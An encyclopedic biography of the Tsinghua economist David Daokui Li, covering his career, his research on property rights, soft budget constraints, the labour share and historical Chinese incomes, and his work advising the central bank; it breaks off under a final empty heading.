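# David Daokui Li, Chinese economist and policy adviser

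## Education and university career

David Daokui Li (Li Daokui in Chinese order, born in December 1963) is an economist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He studies how governments and markets affect each other, mostly in China. Over a career of four decades he has advised China's senior leaders and its central bank, according to The Wire China's podcast interview *David Li on the World's Misconceptions About China*. He sat on the monetary policy committee that advises the central bank from 2010 to 2012, and he belonged to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the national political advisory body, from 2008 to 2023. In 2010 the state broadcaster CCTV chose ten people as the year's figures in the Chinese economy, and Li was the only economist among them, according to Astana Forum's *David Li Daokui*.

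Li trained and taught in the United States and has taken part in Chinese policy debates from the inside, so he can explain Beijing's thinking to foreign audiences in terms a Western economist would use. He is not a government spokesman; his government posts were advisory, and his main employer has always been a university.

His subject grew out of events in China during his youth. Until the late 1970s the state owned nearly all industry. Planners set output and prices, factories handed over their profits, and the state covered their losses. From December 1978 the Communist Party under Deng Xiaoping gradually loosened this system. Farm households could sell what they grew above a quota, coastal zones opened to foreign capital, and for some years many goods had both a planned price and a market price. State-owned enterprises, which belong to the central or a local government, were harder to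 reform. They employed most urban workers, housed them and paid their pensions, so the government could not easily let them fail. In the 1990s it sold or closed many of the smaller ones, and tens of millions of people lost their jobs.

Nobody had a ready theory for an economy that was partly planned and partly market-based. Chinese universities had taught economics on the Soviet model since the 1950s, and few people in the country could analyse banks or company ownership with the tools economists used elsewhere. Chinese students who had gone abroad for doctorates could do so, and both universities and ministries wanted them to return.

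### Training and posts abroad

Li earned his first degree from Tsinghua University in 1985 in management information systems, a subject closer to computing and business administration than to economics. He was in the first class to graduate from the university's School of Economics and Management. He spent 1985–86 as a visiting scholar at the Harvard Institute for International Development, which advised the governments of poorer countries, and completed a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 1992.

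Li's dissertation was titled *Essays on Ownership, Corporation Control and Privatization*, according to Tsinghua University's *Li Daokui (David)*. Its subjects are related because the legal owner of a firm may not be the person who runs it, and a government that sells a firm has to consider who will control it as well as the price. This was a practical matter in 1992, when Russia and its neighbours were starting to sell thousands of state firms while China was keeping most of its own. Li continued to work on the same problem in his papers of the following years.

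Li's advisers included Eric Maskin, who later shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome, and Andrei Shleifer, an authority on privatisation. His profiles differ on the third adviser. The English profile lists Martin Weitzman, whereas Tsinghua University's *李稻葵*, an older profile from the School of Economics and Management, lists János Kornai, the Hungarian economist who coined the term "soft budget constraint" for the situation of a firm that expects rescue when it loses money. Weitzman and Kornai both taught at Harvard at the time. Weitzman is the likelier formal adviser, because his name appears next to the thesis title, but Li later published several papers on Kornai's idea and may well have counted him as a teacher.

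Li was an assistant professor at the University of Michigan from 1992 to 1999. He spent 1997–98 away from Michigan as a national fellow of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University. In 1999 he moved to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology as a tenured associate professor. In 2001–02 he was president of the Chinese Economists Society, an association that began among Chinese economists in the United States.

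Others of his generation returned to China by a similar route. Bai Chong-En, a frequent co-author, also earned a Harvard doctorate, taught in Boston and moved to Hong Kong in 1999. According to Tsinghua University's *白重恩*, Bai took up a "special-term" professorship at Tsinghua in 2002, while still employed in Hong Kong, and a full post in 2004. Li also held a special-term professorship from 2002, so both men could teach in Beijing while based in Hong Kong, before committing themselves to the move.

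### Return to Tsinghua

Li came back to his old university in 2004, to teach and to head a new research centre, according to Munk Debates' *David Daokui Li*, a speaker biography. The university's own records disagree about when he became a professor there. The career table in Tsinghua University's *李稻葵*, the Chinese profile from the School of Social Sciences, has him as professor of finance from 2004, while the English biography has 2006. Unpaid leave probably explains the gap. Li kept his Hong Kong post on those terms from 2004 to 2006, so he was working in Beijing for two years before he finally gave up the other job. (The English employment table is a poor guide on its own. Its dates have slipped against its posts, and on a literal reading Li became dean of Schwarzman College in 2006, seven years before anyone announced it.)

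At the School of Economics and Management he held a Mansfield Freeman chair, one of the school's named professorships; Bai held another. Li still held his in March 2019, according to Boao Forum for Asia's *David Daokui LI* (2019). He taught intermediate microeconomics, in which undergraduates first study the formal theory of consumers and firms, and in 2010 he won a university award for students' favourite teachers. His current post is in the School of Social Sciences, although Tsinghua University's *LI Daokui*, another English profile, lists him in both schools.

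On 13 January 2026, Tsinghua University made Li a Distinguished Professor of Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences. The Chinese title translates more literally as "senior professor". According to the university's *Tsinghua honors fourth cohort of Distinguished Professors* (2026), it is Tsinghua's highest academic honour in philosophy and the social sciences, and Li and the management scholar Chen Jian were the only recipients in that round. In describing Li's research, the university emphasised his efforts to derive economic theory from China's experience.

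### Schwarzman College

Outside China, Li's best-known university job was dean of Schwarzman College. Stephen Schwarzman, co-founder of the American investment firm Blackstone, announced the programme in April 2013 and modelled it on Oxford's Rhodes Scholarships for foreign students. He planned to bring up to 200 students a year to Tsinghua for a one-year master's degree and house them in a new residential college. Schwarzman gave $100 million and set out to raise another $200 million, half of which he had already raised, according to Schwarzman Scholars' *American Financier Stephen A. Schwarzman Endows International Scholarship Program in China* (2013). BP was the leading corporate donor, and Boeing and General Electric also gave. Bradsher (2013), in *$300 Million Scholarship for Study in China Signals a New Focus*, described the backers as mostly Western blue-chip companies with interests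 in China.

Li already had the title of dean at the announcement, when the college had no building or students, so Tsinghua's Chinese table dates his term as director of the programme and dean of the college from 2013. The English biography gives 2014, perhaps counting only the college. In its report on the first year, Schwarzman Scholars listed new offices in New York and Beijing, curriculum preparation and the hiring of staff. Schwarzman College reported that Li and two deputies briefed the head of Tsinghua's governing council on the arrangements a week before the opening in September 2016. The programme also had an executive director, Nigel Thrift. Schwarzman Scholars (2018) later described the dean's job as working with the executive director and with managers in both cities on everything from courses to student life.

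More than 3,000 people applied for the first class of Schwarzman Scholars. Readers cut the list to 300, and panels of business leaders, former heads of state and university presidents interviewed them in Beijing, Bangkok, London and New York, according to Schwarzman Scholars (2016). The class that arrived had 110 members, according to Schwarzman College: 51 from the United States, 23 from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, and 36 from elsewhere. The organisers had by then raised $435 million and increased their target to more than $450 million. They called it the largest internationally funded philanthropic effort in China's history.

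Li left the deanship in 2017. In September 2018 the programme named Xue Lan, a public policy scholar and former dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, as dean. Schwarzman hosted some 1,300 former students at the programme's tenth reunion in Beijing in April 2026, according to *Blackstone’s Steve Schwarzman built a program to teach young leaders about China* (2026).

The college opened while the Communist Party was tightening its control over Chinese universities. Li, the college's dean, said in AFP's *US billionaire echoes Rhodes with China scholarship* that it was a "special education zone", free of the usual censorship of the internet and teaching. He took the phrase from the special economic zones where China first tested market reforms. He said "everything can be discussed at international standards of academic freedom" at the college, because the scholars were there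 to understand China and would later go home and change their own countries' politics. He conceded that not all other Tsinghua students had the same freedoms, calling the matter "complicated".

This answer was candid, but its reasoning fits the foreign students much better than those from mainland China, for whom going home to change politics means something quite different. William Nee of Amnesty International warned more generally, telling AFP that China had in the past tried to make prominent foreigners think academic debate was more open than it was. Blackstone also had business ties to one of the college's donors, the Chinese insurer Anbang, to which it had sold $6.5 billion of luxury property earlier in 2016.

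In January 2020, Allen-Ebrahimian, a journalist who covers China, made a sharper criticism in The Atlantic, about admissions. She reported that officials from the Party School, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the United Front Work Department, the Party's arm for political influence, had joined a discussion about selection. The United Front official was a senior member of the department. She relied on an article on Tsinghua's own website, according to which the participants had discussed "how to select China's future leaders". She took this as evidence that the Party valued the programme and wanted to leave nothing to chance. She granted that foreign students got a rare look at the future elite of a one-party state, but she saw a growing "moral hazard" for Western universities, whose partnerships continued as repression deepened.

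At the programme's opening, its defenders had predicted that China would become more open. Peter Salovey, then president of Yale, told AFP that he expected "continued movement" towards academic freedom, because the country knew that creativity comes from liberal education and because more Chinese were travelling abroad. Schwarzman argued that Xi Jinping wanted two Chinese universities among the world's top ten within twenty years, and that they could not get there without opening up. Both forecasts concerned China as a whole, and Allen-Ebrahimian's account of the following years is evidence against them. Li's claim was narrower and has held up better, because he promised free discussion only inside one building, and events elsewhere in China do not refute that. But his claim does not answer a complaint about admissions. The phrase "China's future leaders" suggests that the officials were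 mainly concerned with the Chinese applicants, who made up about a fifth of the first class, and the Party's interest in them is easy to understand.

### From CCWE to ACCEPT

Li returned to lead the Center for China in the World Economy (CCWE), a research centre in the school where he held his chair. The centre dates from September 2004, according to Brookings-Tsinghua Center's *David Dollar对话李稻葵* (2017), a notice for a public talk. It was formally launched on 31 October 2005, four years after China joined the World Trade Organization. BP paid for its establishment and first operations, and the company's chief executive, John Browne, spoke at the ceremony, according to Tsinghua University's *Formal Launch of Center for China in the World Economy(CCWE)* (2005). Its purpose was to study and promote China's integration into the world economy. It drew on people from universities, government and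 business, and advised government agencies on policy.

In 2018 Li became director of the Academic Center for Chinese Economic Practice and Thinking (ACCEPT), which had evolved from CCWE, according to the New Development Bank's *Prof. David Daokui Li*. The new name marks a change of emphasis from China's place in a world economy that others had largely built to what economists in general can learn from the actions of Chinese governments and firms since 1978.

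Much of this work falls under "government and economics", the field that Li and his former adviser Maskin propose, which studies how governments' incentives and conduct shape markets. They are co-presidents of a learned society for the field, and in 2025 ACCEPT founded a Chinese-language journal, *Research in Government and Economics*, with Li as editor-in-chief. Its publisher, Tsinghua University Press, describes its subject as government acting directly in the market as well as making the rules. The journal is intended for both economists anywhere and Chinese policymakers, and the Ministry of Education supervises it. One of the journal's stated aims is, in official language, to help build an "autonomous knowledge system" for Chinese social science, which fits a little awkwardly with its other aim of developing theories that hold for any country.

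ACCEPT also reaches a wider public through the Tsinghua University Forum of China and the World Economy, a recurring conference on the state of the economy. The 46th forum, on 8 January 2024, covered the outlook for the year. Besides Li, the speakers included a vice-chairman of the CPPCC's economic committee and the executive deputy director of Tsinghua's artificial intelligence institute, according to Tsinghua University (2024). The 50th forum was held in January 2026, within days of Li receiving his new title.

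## Research on ownership, government and growth

Li's dissertation and most of his papers over the next decade were about who controls a firm. The papers deal with companies whose survival depends on officials as much as on customers. After his return to Beijing, he wrote more about the economy as a whole, including workers' share of national income, Chinese incomes in earlier centuries and local government debt.

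### Ambiguous property rights

Some of rural China's most successful firms were township and village enterprises, in which local governments had a stake and managers could not be sure who would make the final decisions. By 1995 the industrial ones had overtaken state-owned enterprises in total output value, according to Sun's *Ownership reform in China's township and village enterprises*. Their success did not fit the usual view among economists, who expect a firm to do best when its ownership is clear because an owner who is sure of keeping the profits has good reason to invest.

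In *A Theory of Ambiguous Property Rights in Transition Economies* (1996), Li described ownership as ambiguous when owners' rights are not guaranteed in advance and owners have to fight for actual control later. He argued that ambiguous ownership arises because the surrounding market is immature, and that it can be efficient in those conditions.

Nhat Le's *Contingent Delegation and Ambiguous Property Rights* presents a simplified version of the model. An entrepreneur invests in a firm and needs help only if things go badly, in which case the firm falls into a legal dispute and loses everything unless a local official steps in. The two cannot write a contract that settles who will be in charge in each case, because their efforts are too complex to describe. At the start, she can decide only whether to own the firm alone or share it with the local government.

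A sole owner keeps all the profit in a good year. In a bad year she has to buy help from an outsider who has no competitors and does not know what the firm earns. He charges a monopoly price, which some firms worth saving cannot pay. An official who owns part of the firm can see its accounts. He and the other owner then bargain over a sum they both know, so every rescue worth its cost goes ahead. In return, the official also gets a share of the profit in good years.

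To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose profit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, so it averages 100, and helping costs the official nothing. As sole owner, the entrepreneur expects 100 in a good year. In a bad year, the official earns the most by charging 100 for help. She can pay that only half the time and keeps an average of 50 when she does, so she expects 25.

Now suppose she shares the firm, and in a good year she could earn 80% of the profit without the official's co-operation. They split the other 20%, which leaves her with 90 on average. In a bad year neither can earn anything without the other, so they split the profit equally and she expects 50.

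If good and bad years are equally likely, sharing gives her 70 and sole ownership 62.5. If nine years in ten are good, sole ownership gives her 92.5 and sharing 86. The two are equal when the chance of a good year is about 71%. Profit grows with investment in this model, so she invests more under whichever arrangement pays her better.

The advantage of having an official as a partner fades as courts, banks and suppliers improve. Firms then need officials to rescue them less often, but the official still takes a share of the profits in every good year. The advantage also depends on the official being useful. If his help is costly to provide, the entrepreneur gains less from the partnership.

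The later history fits the theory fairly well. According to Sun, township and village enterprises lost ground from 1996. In a study of rural China, Jin and Qian found that the legacy of central planning favoured these enterprises, while market development favoured private firms. They also found that the enterprises raised government revenue and non-farm employment, but had no significant effect on rural incomes at a given level of employment. Officials therefore had reasons to like these enterprises whether or not they were efficient.

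Other theories predict much the same pattern. In Che and Qian's *Insecure Property Rights and Government Ownership of Firms*, the national government may seize a firm's revenue, so private owners hide what they earn. A local government that owns firms can serve the national government's interests better, so the national government has reason to take less from it. Evidence that these firms did well in poor market conditions does little to distinguish this account from Li's.

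*A Theory of Ambiguous Property Rights* (He, 2019) disputes the result itself, using a model in which clear and ambiguous ownership are equally efficient in the short and long run. If the model is right, the spread of ambiguous ownership is not evidence that it worked better.

Le's objection matters most for applying the theory outside China. Li's model assumes that the official is useful and that the two sides deal with each other only once. Officials in other former planned economies preyed on firms too, yet many small firms there went underground and criminals controlled some of the large ones. Le argues that China differed because Beijing gave more autonomy to local officials whose economies did well, so they had something to lose by preying on firms.

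### The soft budget constraint

János Kornai described the soft budget constraint in socialist enterprises. Their managers expected the state to cover any losses, so they had little reason to control costs.

Maskin and Mathias Dewatripont argued in 1995 that governments may rescue bad projects even when they regret having started them. Suppose a state has spent 10 on a factory, and spending another 5 would return 7. The factory was a mistake, since it returns only 7 on a total of 15, but the first 10 can't be recovered, so spending the other 5 now brings a gain of 2. Managers who foresee this can propose poor projects and count on the extra money.

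Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, used data on Chinese enterprises to test three explanations of why the constraint is soft. Politicians may want firms to keep unneeded staff, lenders may know too little about a project or be unable to commit to cutting it off, or managers and workers may control the firm and pay themselves too much. As signs of these causes, they looked in loss-making firms for workers outside production, investments with below-average returns, and excessive bonuses, respectively. All three contributed significantly to the losses, and they found no evidence that firms cut back on any of them when they lost money.

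They concluded that the data supported all three theories. That is plausible, but it leaves open which cause matters most, and the answer affects policy. Selling the firm should solve the problem if government ownership is the root cause, but if the cause is the duty to keep people employed, a private owner with the same duty will need rescuing too. Lixing Li (2008), in *Employment burden, government ownership and soft budget constraints*, tested these two explanations against each other using a later survey of Chinese firms.

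Li then turned to banks, since a firm can keep losing money only if somebody keeps lending to it. In *The Soft Budget Constraint of Banks*, which the *Journal of Comparative Economics* published in 2007, Du and Li (2006) argued that banks naturally face hard budget constraints. Most of their money comes from depositors, whom they repay on a first-come, first-served basis. A bank whose investments have failed therefore finds it very difficult to raise new money, and bankers who know this choose their investments carefully.

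In this account, modern governments weakened that discipline because they can save a failing bank and want to spare the public immediate harm. Bankers then take more risks, and governments respond by regulating what banks may invest in. Du and Li supported the argument with six centuries of banking history and a statistical analysis of recent data, in which governments less able to commit to letting banks fail had stricter regulation.

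Du and Li's dating of the change looks oversimplified. Fortune (2024) found that the Council of Ten, which governed Venice, supported troubled banks some 500 years before a modern US Treasury secretary did so. Venice was an aristocratic republic, not a modern welfare-minded government. Fortune also counted 12 banking crises with state bailouts in Britain between 1800 and 2008, 13 in the United States and 15 in France. Du and Li's mechanism can still hold, since any state with money and a reason to fear a bank's collapse might step in.

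### The labour share

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital and the state. It was falling in China in the 2000s, and many commentators blamed employers. In *Changes in the labor share of GDP*, first published in Chinese in the *Economic Research Journal*, Li, Liu and Wang (2009) asked whether the fall was unique to China.

Li and his co-authors compared national accounts from countries at different levels of income and found that the labour share follows a U-shaped curve. It falls as a poor country industrialises, reaches a low point at an income of about $6,000 a head (in 2000 prices, adjusted for purchasing power), and then rises. China was roughly on this path, and they expected its labour share to start rising within about two years.

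One way to explain such a curve is to divide the economy into farming and industry. Most farm income goes to the people who work the land, while much factory income goes to the owners of machines, so workers' average share of income falls as people leave the farms. Factory wages also stay low while many villagers are waiting for jobs, and catch up once employers have to compete for workers. Li returned to this two-part economy in a 2015 paper with Xu Xiang.

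Lan, Fang and Ma reported that, on one official measure, China's labour share fell from 53.42% in 1990 to 39.74% in 2007, then recovered to 47.46% by 2016. This low point was close to where Li and his co-authors had forecast it.

Much of the fall, however, came from a change in accounting methods. Bai Chong-En, a frequent co-author of Li's, and Qian Zhenjie found a drop of 10.73 percentage points between 1995 and 2004, almost half of it in the last year. The accounting change alone lowered the 2004 figure by 6.29 points. Of the 5.48-point fall up to 2003, the move out of farming explained 3.36 points, which supports the idea of a two-part economy, and changes within industries explained the other 2.12. In manufacturing and related industries, the main cause was the restructuring of state-owned enterprises, followed by growing monopoly power.

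The recovery is uncertain for the same reason. Statisticians changed their definitions several times, and provinces adopted the changes in different years. Another official series, based on flows of funds between households, firms and government, shows no comparable upturn. It stood at almost 60% until 2003, dropped in 2004 and then stayed near 50% for the next decade.

*劳动收入份额“U形”演变规律的新解释* ("A New Explanation of the U-Shaped Pattern in Labour's Share of Income") offers a rival explanation of the curve, attributing it to capital and technology. New techniques in China have mostly favoured capital over labour, and the labour share rises only after capital per worker passes about 63,800 yuan. Most regions in the study had not reached that point. Capital per worker and income per head usually rise together, so it is hard to tell from national figures alone which is responsible for the curve.

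### Historical incomes and local debt

Li and the economic historian Guan Hanhui also estimated China's output under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), in papers published in 2009 and 2010. They later worked with Stephen Broadberry of Oxford on a longer series, and their 2018 article, *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, covers the years 980 to 1850.

No government before the twentieth century measured national income, so Li and his co-authors estimated China's from output. For farming, they combined records of cultivated land with estimates of yields. They added the output of industry and services, divided the total by population and converted the result into a common unit to compare China with European countries for which others had made similar estimates.

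Li and his co-authors found that China led the world in income per head under the Northern Song dynasty, around the year 1000, but had fallen behind Italy by 1300. Income per head dropped in the eighteenth century as the population grew faster than output. By 1850 it was about $600 in 1990 prices, roughly a fifth of the British level. The estimates imply that by 1750 the gap with Europe was already too wide for even China's richest region, the Yangzi delta, to have kept up. Some historians hold that the delta kept pace with England until about 1800.

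The estimates are weakest in their source data. They rely on Chinese land and population records that were kept to collect taxes, and both landowners and officials had reasons to misreport. The historians Kent Deng and Patrick O'Brien have argued that such records cannot support estimates of this kind. In 2021, Peter Solar pointed out errors in the calculations, and Broadberry, Guan and Li published corrected figures but kept their main conclusion. The estimates are more reliable for the broad order of events than for any single date.

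Modern local government debt is also hard to measure. Li presented an estimate in December 2023 and published a paper with Zhang He in *Finance & Trade Economics* a year later. They put the debt in 2020 about 50% above the estimates of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Most of the borrowed money had gone into infrastructure, and Li concluded that local governments could not carry the debt without help from the central government.

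Bonds that local governments issue in their own names are easy to count. Debt is harder to count when it belongs to financing vehicles, the companies that cities and provinces set up to borrow for roads, railways and industrial parks. Estimates of the total vary widely because they depend on which of these companies' debts the estimator expects the government to end up paying. In November 2024 the finance ministry put "hidden" local debt at 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, while the IMF put the debt of the financing vehicles alone at about 60 trillion. A higher total may therefore reflect a wider definition as well as newly discovered loans. The soft budget constraint is also relevant, because lenders treat a vehicle's debt as the government's when they expect a rescue.

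### Government and economics

A common theme in Li's work on firms, banks and local debt is that governments have aims of their own and markets adapt to them. In *Government and economics*, Li and Maskin (2021) proposed making this a field of study. Maskin, Li's former thesis adviser, has led the Society for the Analysis of Government and Economics with him since 2019.

They start from the growth of government spending, which averaged about 10% of national output in 1870 and 38.5% in 2018. They argue that existing fields each miss part of what such large governments do. Public economics typically assumes that a government wants the best for society and works out which policies would achieve it, but does not predict which policies the government will choose. Public choice treats politicians as self-interested but concentrates on rich Western countries. Political economy studies elections and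 lobbying, but many powerful officials never face an election and care more about promotion.

They propose several specific questions. One is whether a local government treats businesses better if it keeps part of the taxes it collects from them. Another is why China and Germany tend to support employers in a recession while the United States sends money to households. A third, which bears directly on Li's debt estimates, is how far officials borrow freely because their successors will have to repay.

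Li and Maskin draw their historical evidence from the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea and China during periods of rapid growth. Japan's government built model factories and sold 21 state-owned ones to private firms between 1884 and 1893. It also lent Mitsubishi more than 30 ships free of charge, which helped the company drive an American competitor off the route to Shanghai. In China, local governments take over farmland for a fee that villagers cannot negotiate, prepare it and pass it to industry. Li and Maskin call this fast and efficient, and credit it with helping Tesla to start production in Shanghai within a year, but they do not weigh the villagers' losses against the gain.

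All five cases are successes. Many governments have protected industries and directed credit with poor results, and without comparing those cases it is hard to know why these five succeeded.

Li and Maskin found that a score ten points higher on the World Bank's 100-point Doing Business index was associated with economic growth about 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points faster. They state that this is only a correlation, and that the index does not always distinguish an active government from one that leaves business alone. Three months after their paper appeared, the World Bank abandoned the index because of data irregularities that affected the scores of China and other countries.

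A second test used six World Bank measures of governance. Effective government was associated with faster growth in income per head, as Li and Maskin expected, but the rule of law and control of corruption were associated with slower growth. The six measures overlap, which can produce odd results when they are used in the same calculation. Even so, the results are more mixed than Li and Maskin's summary of a positive link between growth and the quality of government.

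It is doubtful that government and economics is a distinct field. Li and Maskin cite earlier research on the promotion of Chinese officials and on the soft budget constraint, some of it their own. Justin Yifu Lin's "new structural economics" also studies how governments help industries to develop. Li and Maskin's contribution is mainly their choice of subject. They focus on career officials and emerging economies, and study market and government failures together. *What Is Government and Economics?*, a 2025 paper from Tsinghua and Harvard, defines the field by government behaviour and the incentives behind it, which political economists could reasonably say they already study.

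## Policy advice and books for the public

Li advised officials while also studying their behavior. His best-known advisory post was on the central bank's monetary policy committee, where he served for two years.

### The monetary policy committee

The committee inside China's central bank does not have the power to set interest rates, unlike its counterparts in the United States and the euro area. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on the People's Bank* (2003), the central bank must get the State Council's approval before it acts on the annual money supply, interest rates or exchange rates. The law protects the bank from interference by local governments and other government departments, but the bank works under the State Council's leadership.

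The committee advises on these decisions at quarterly meetings. If more than two-thirds of its members approve the minutes or a piece of advice, the People's Bank of China attaches it to the proposals it sends to the State Council, according to the bank's *Monetary Policy Committee*.

Most members are senior officials. The year after Li left, the People's Bank of China (2013) listed 15 members: its governor and three deputies, three officials from the State Council and the economic ministries, the head of the statistics bureau, three financial regulators, the chairman of the bankers' association and three academics. With 15 members, advice needs 11 votes, and six members must agree to demand an extra meeting. The three academics therefore could not block advice that everyone else supported or call a meeting by themselves.

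An academic member of the central bank's Monetary Policy Committee can contribute arguments and outside research and explain policy to the public. The post gave Li "knowledge of official thinking but little influence over policy decisions", according to China Daily's *China should raise rates* (2010). Enodo Economics (2021) called the committee much more constrained than its Western counterparts and noted that the working arrangement between the bank and the State Council is not public. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much any member's advice mattered. The Communist Party's role has since become more explicit. Rules amended in January 2024 require the committee to follow the Party's leadership and report important matters to its Central Committee, according to Global Times' *Chinese central bank's Monetary Policy Committee is reshuffled* (2024).

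The central bank appointed Li to its monetary policy committee on 29 March 2010, together with Zhou Qiren of Peking University and Xia Bin of the Development Research Center, a think-tank under the State Council. They replaced Fan Gang, previously the only academic on the committee. Beijing Review's *Banking Consultants* (2010) described the increase from one economist to three as a sign that academics were becoming more important in monetary policy.

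China was then emerging from a huge stimulus programme. On the day of the appointment, Zhou wrote on his blog that the government should end it, and Li had already warned of inflation (Zhang, 2010, *Three scholars to advise central bank*). So the government had chosen at least two advisers known to worry about loose money.

### Inflation and house prices

Li was soon arguing for higher interest rates. In April 2010 consumer prices were 2.8% higher than a year earlier, while the benchmark one-year deposit rate was 2.25%, so savings were losing purchasing power. Li wanted the central bank to raise deposit rates before people came to expect such losses. He also hoped that higher rates would deflate a bubble in expensive housing, according to GlobalCapital's *China urged to hike interest rates*. The central bank instead raised its reserve requirement, the share of deposits that banks must hold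 back from lending.

Li told the Financial Times that China's housing problem was "much, much more fundamental" than the American and British ones before the 2008 financial crisis. He said high prices could cause social unrest as well as a crash, and could slow economic growth by keeping people from moving to cities. He gave the interview, which appeared in The Irish Times' *Chinese housing market a big threat* (2010), shortly before the State Council announced that it had approved a plan to reform property taxes.

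By late June he was less worried about inflation. Share prices had fallen and people expected smaller price rises, so he saw "no basis for a rate increase" even with inflation above 3%, according to SMM's *China's need to raise interest rates less pressing, PBOC adviser Li says*.

That autumn he called for an immediate increase in interest rates. In an ideal world without politics, he said, the deposit rate should be half a percentage point above inflation. He argued that low rates in effect taxed savers to subsidise investors, which left households with less to spend. GlobalCapital's *Alarm raised on Chinese interest rates*, which reported these remarks, noted that he was speaking as a Tsinghua professor, not for the committee. Analysts had expected no increase until the second quarter of 2011, but the central bank raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point in October, its first increase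 since 2007, according to SHINE's *Reserve ratio may increase*.

For most of Li's term, the deposit rate was far below the level his rule required. Inflation reached 5.1% in November 2010, so the rule required a deposit rate of 5.6%, but the actual rate was 2.5%. By mid-May 2011 the bank had raised rates four times. If each increase was a quarter of a point, the deposit rate was then 3.25%, about two points below inflation. The gap closed only in early 2012, mainly because inflation fell. In February, inflation was 3.2% and the deposit rate was 3.5%.

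Li warned in China Daily's *Rates hike needed to tame inflation* (2011) that raising interest rates too fast would attract "hot money", short-term funds that move between countries in search of higher returns. According to Reuters, Yi Gang, a deputy governor of the central bank, had urged caution for the same reason in January, when Li was calling a first-quarter increase reasonable. Li seems to have moved towards the bank's position on this point.

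In March 2011 Li attributed most of the inflation to rising costs, specifically more expensive imported materials and wages that had grown by 17–20% the year before. Wang (2011) reported in *Adviser* that Li recommended tax cuts and a budget deficit of 5% of national output, when the government planned 2%.

Tax cuts usually add to inflation because people have more to spend. Li thought China could cut taxes anyway because demand was lagging behind supply and factories had spare capacity. But nine months earlier he had said the economy still showed signs of overheating, and he did not explain what had changed.

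In March, Li expected inflation to average 5% in 2011, and in May he lowered his forecast to 4.2–4.3%, according to China Economic Review's *CPI rise to be 4.2-4.3% in 2011, central bank adviser says*. The official figure for the year was 5.4%.

### The renminbi

Foreign governments paid more attention to the yuan, which the United States accused China of keeping cheap to help its exporters. China loosened the yuan's link to the dollar in June 2010. In October Li said the country could withstand a rise of 3–5% a year, provided it was gradual enough not to bankrupt exporters. By then the yuan had gained 2.1% since mid-June, according to *Yuan could move 3 to 5 percent a year* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2010).

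Li did not want China to set the pace of the yuan's rise under foreign pressure. In *No repeat of Japan's mistake* (Wang 2010), he said China would not repeat Japan's error of the 1980s, when it let the yen soar to satisfy other countries. He argued that China could reduce its trade surplus in other ways, such as encouraging domestic spending and importing more.

Li doubted that a stronger yuan would also reduce inflation by making imports cheaper. He argued that China buys so much oil and ore that suppliers would raise their prices as the yuan rose. If the yuan gained 5% and sellers charged 5% more in dollars, Chinese buyers would save almost nothing. This is possible, but it assumes that suppliers can raise prices by the full amount. Many commodities trade on world markets, where China is a large buyer but not the only one, so a stronger yuan would probably bring some saving.

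By early 2012 the yuan had risen nearly 30% since 2005, and Li thought it was close to a balanced level, according to SHINE's *PBOC adviser predicts yuan stability in 18 months*. He wanted the central bank to let it move more freely in both directions. That March, Xinmin Evening News (2012) reported that Li suggested raising the yuan's daily movement limit from 0.5% in small steps, with the first keeping it below 1%. In April the government doubled the limit to 1%.

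### The end of his term and his influence

Li had left the committee by then. His term expired in March 2012, along with those of Zhou and Xia, according to the People's Bank of China's *Membership of Monetary Policy Committee Adjusted* (2012). One of their successors was Qian Yingyi, the dean of Li's school at Tsinghua. All three left together, so the change looks like routine rotation rather than a response to Li's views.

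Li was a member of the Monetary Policy Committee in 2010–2012, as Tsinghua states, not in 2016–2018, as Wikipedia does. Fan Gang, Huang Yiping and Bai Chong-En replaced Qian and his colleagues when their terms ended, according to the People's Bank of China's *Monetary Policy Committee Announces Changes in Members*. Huang's first term ran from 2015 to 2018, according to Peking University's *Prof. Huang Yiping Reappointed to Central Bank's Monetary Policy Commission* (2024).

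Interest rates, property taxes and the exchange rate all moved in the direction Li favoured, but that is weak evidence that he influenced them. Rising inflation was a reason to raise interest rates whatever he said. The property tax plan came so soon after his interview that he may already have known about it. China Research Center's *China's Response to U.S. Pressure to Revalue the RMB* attributes the currency changes of June 2010 and April 2012 to American pressure, which Li said should not decide the matter. The government did not adopt his more distinctive proposals, such as immediately raising deposit rates above inflation or running a much larger deficit. He may have been more persuasive in private, but in public he was a well-informed commentator who usually wanted to go further than the government did.

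### Other advisory posts

Li was a member of the CPPCC from 2008 to 2023. Its roughly 2,000 members meet every March, during the national legislature's annual session. They can submit written proposals to the government, and a few speak to the full meeting, but they do not vote on laws. In his last term, Li also belonged to the CPPCC's economic committee and its standing committee, which meets between the annual sessions.

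In March 2015 Li spoke to the full meeting about why small firms struggled to borrow. Xinmin Evening News (2015) reported that he compared the financial system to a grocery that should sell both soy sauce and salt but stocks only soy sauce. People who want salt for pickling have to buy soy sauce, which lengthens the queue and raises the price. Likewise, borrowers who would be better served by other kinds of finance were competing for bank loans. Li also described banks that promised a firm a new loan once it repaid the old one, then took the money and delayed the new loan, and some owners turned to loan sharks.

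In 2021 Li suggested a committee to develop and regulate the digital economy. He also called for a unified carbon market and a carbon tax, his first proposal on carbon emissions, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua economist Li Daokui suggests to levy carbon tax*.

Li can comment at an earlier stage through the expert committees for China's five-year plans, which set the government's economic and social goals. According to Tsinghua University, he served on the committees for the twelfth, thirteenth and fourteenth plans and is now on the one for the fifteenth, which covers 2026 to 2030. The repeated appointments suggest the planners find him useful, but they do not show which parts of a plan, if any, came from him.

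In July 2019, Li became the first chief economist of the New Development Bank, a post he has since left. A chief economist can shape a lender's research and its view of the countries it lends to, but does not usually approve loans. The original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) set up the bank to finance infrastructure and sustainable development. In 2015, the year it opened, Li co-wrote an article on what was new about it.

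### The 2020 remark on medicines

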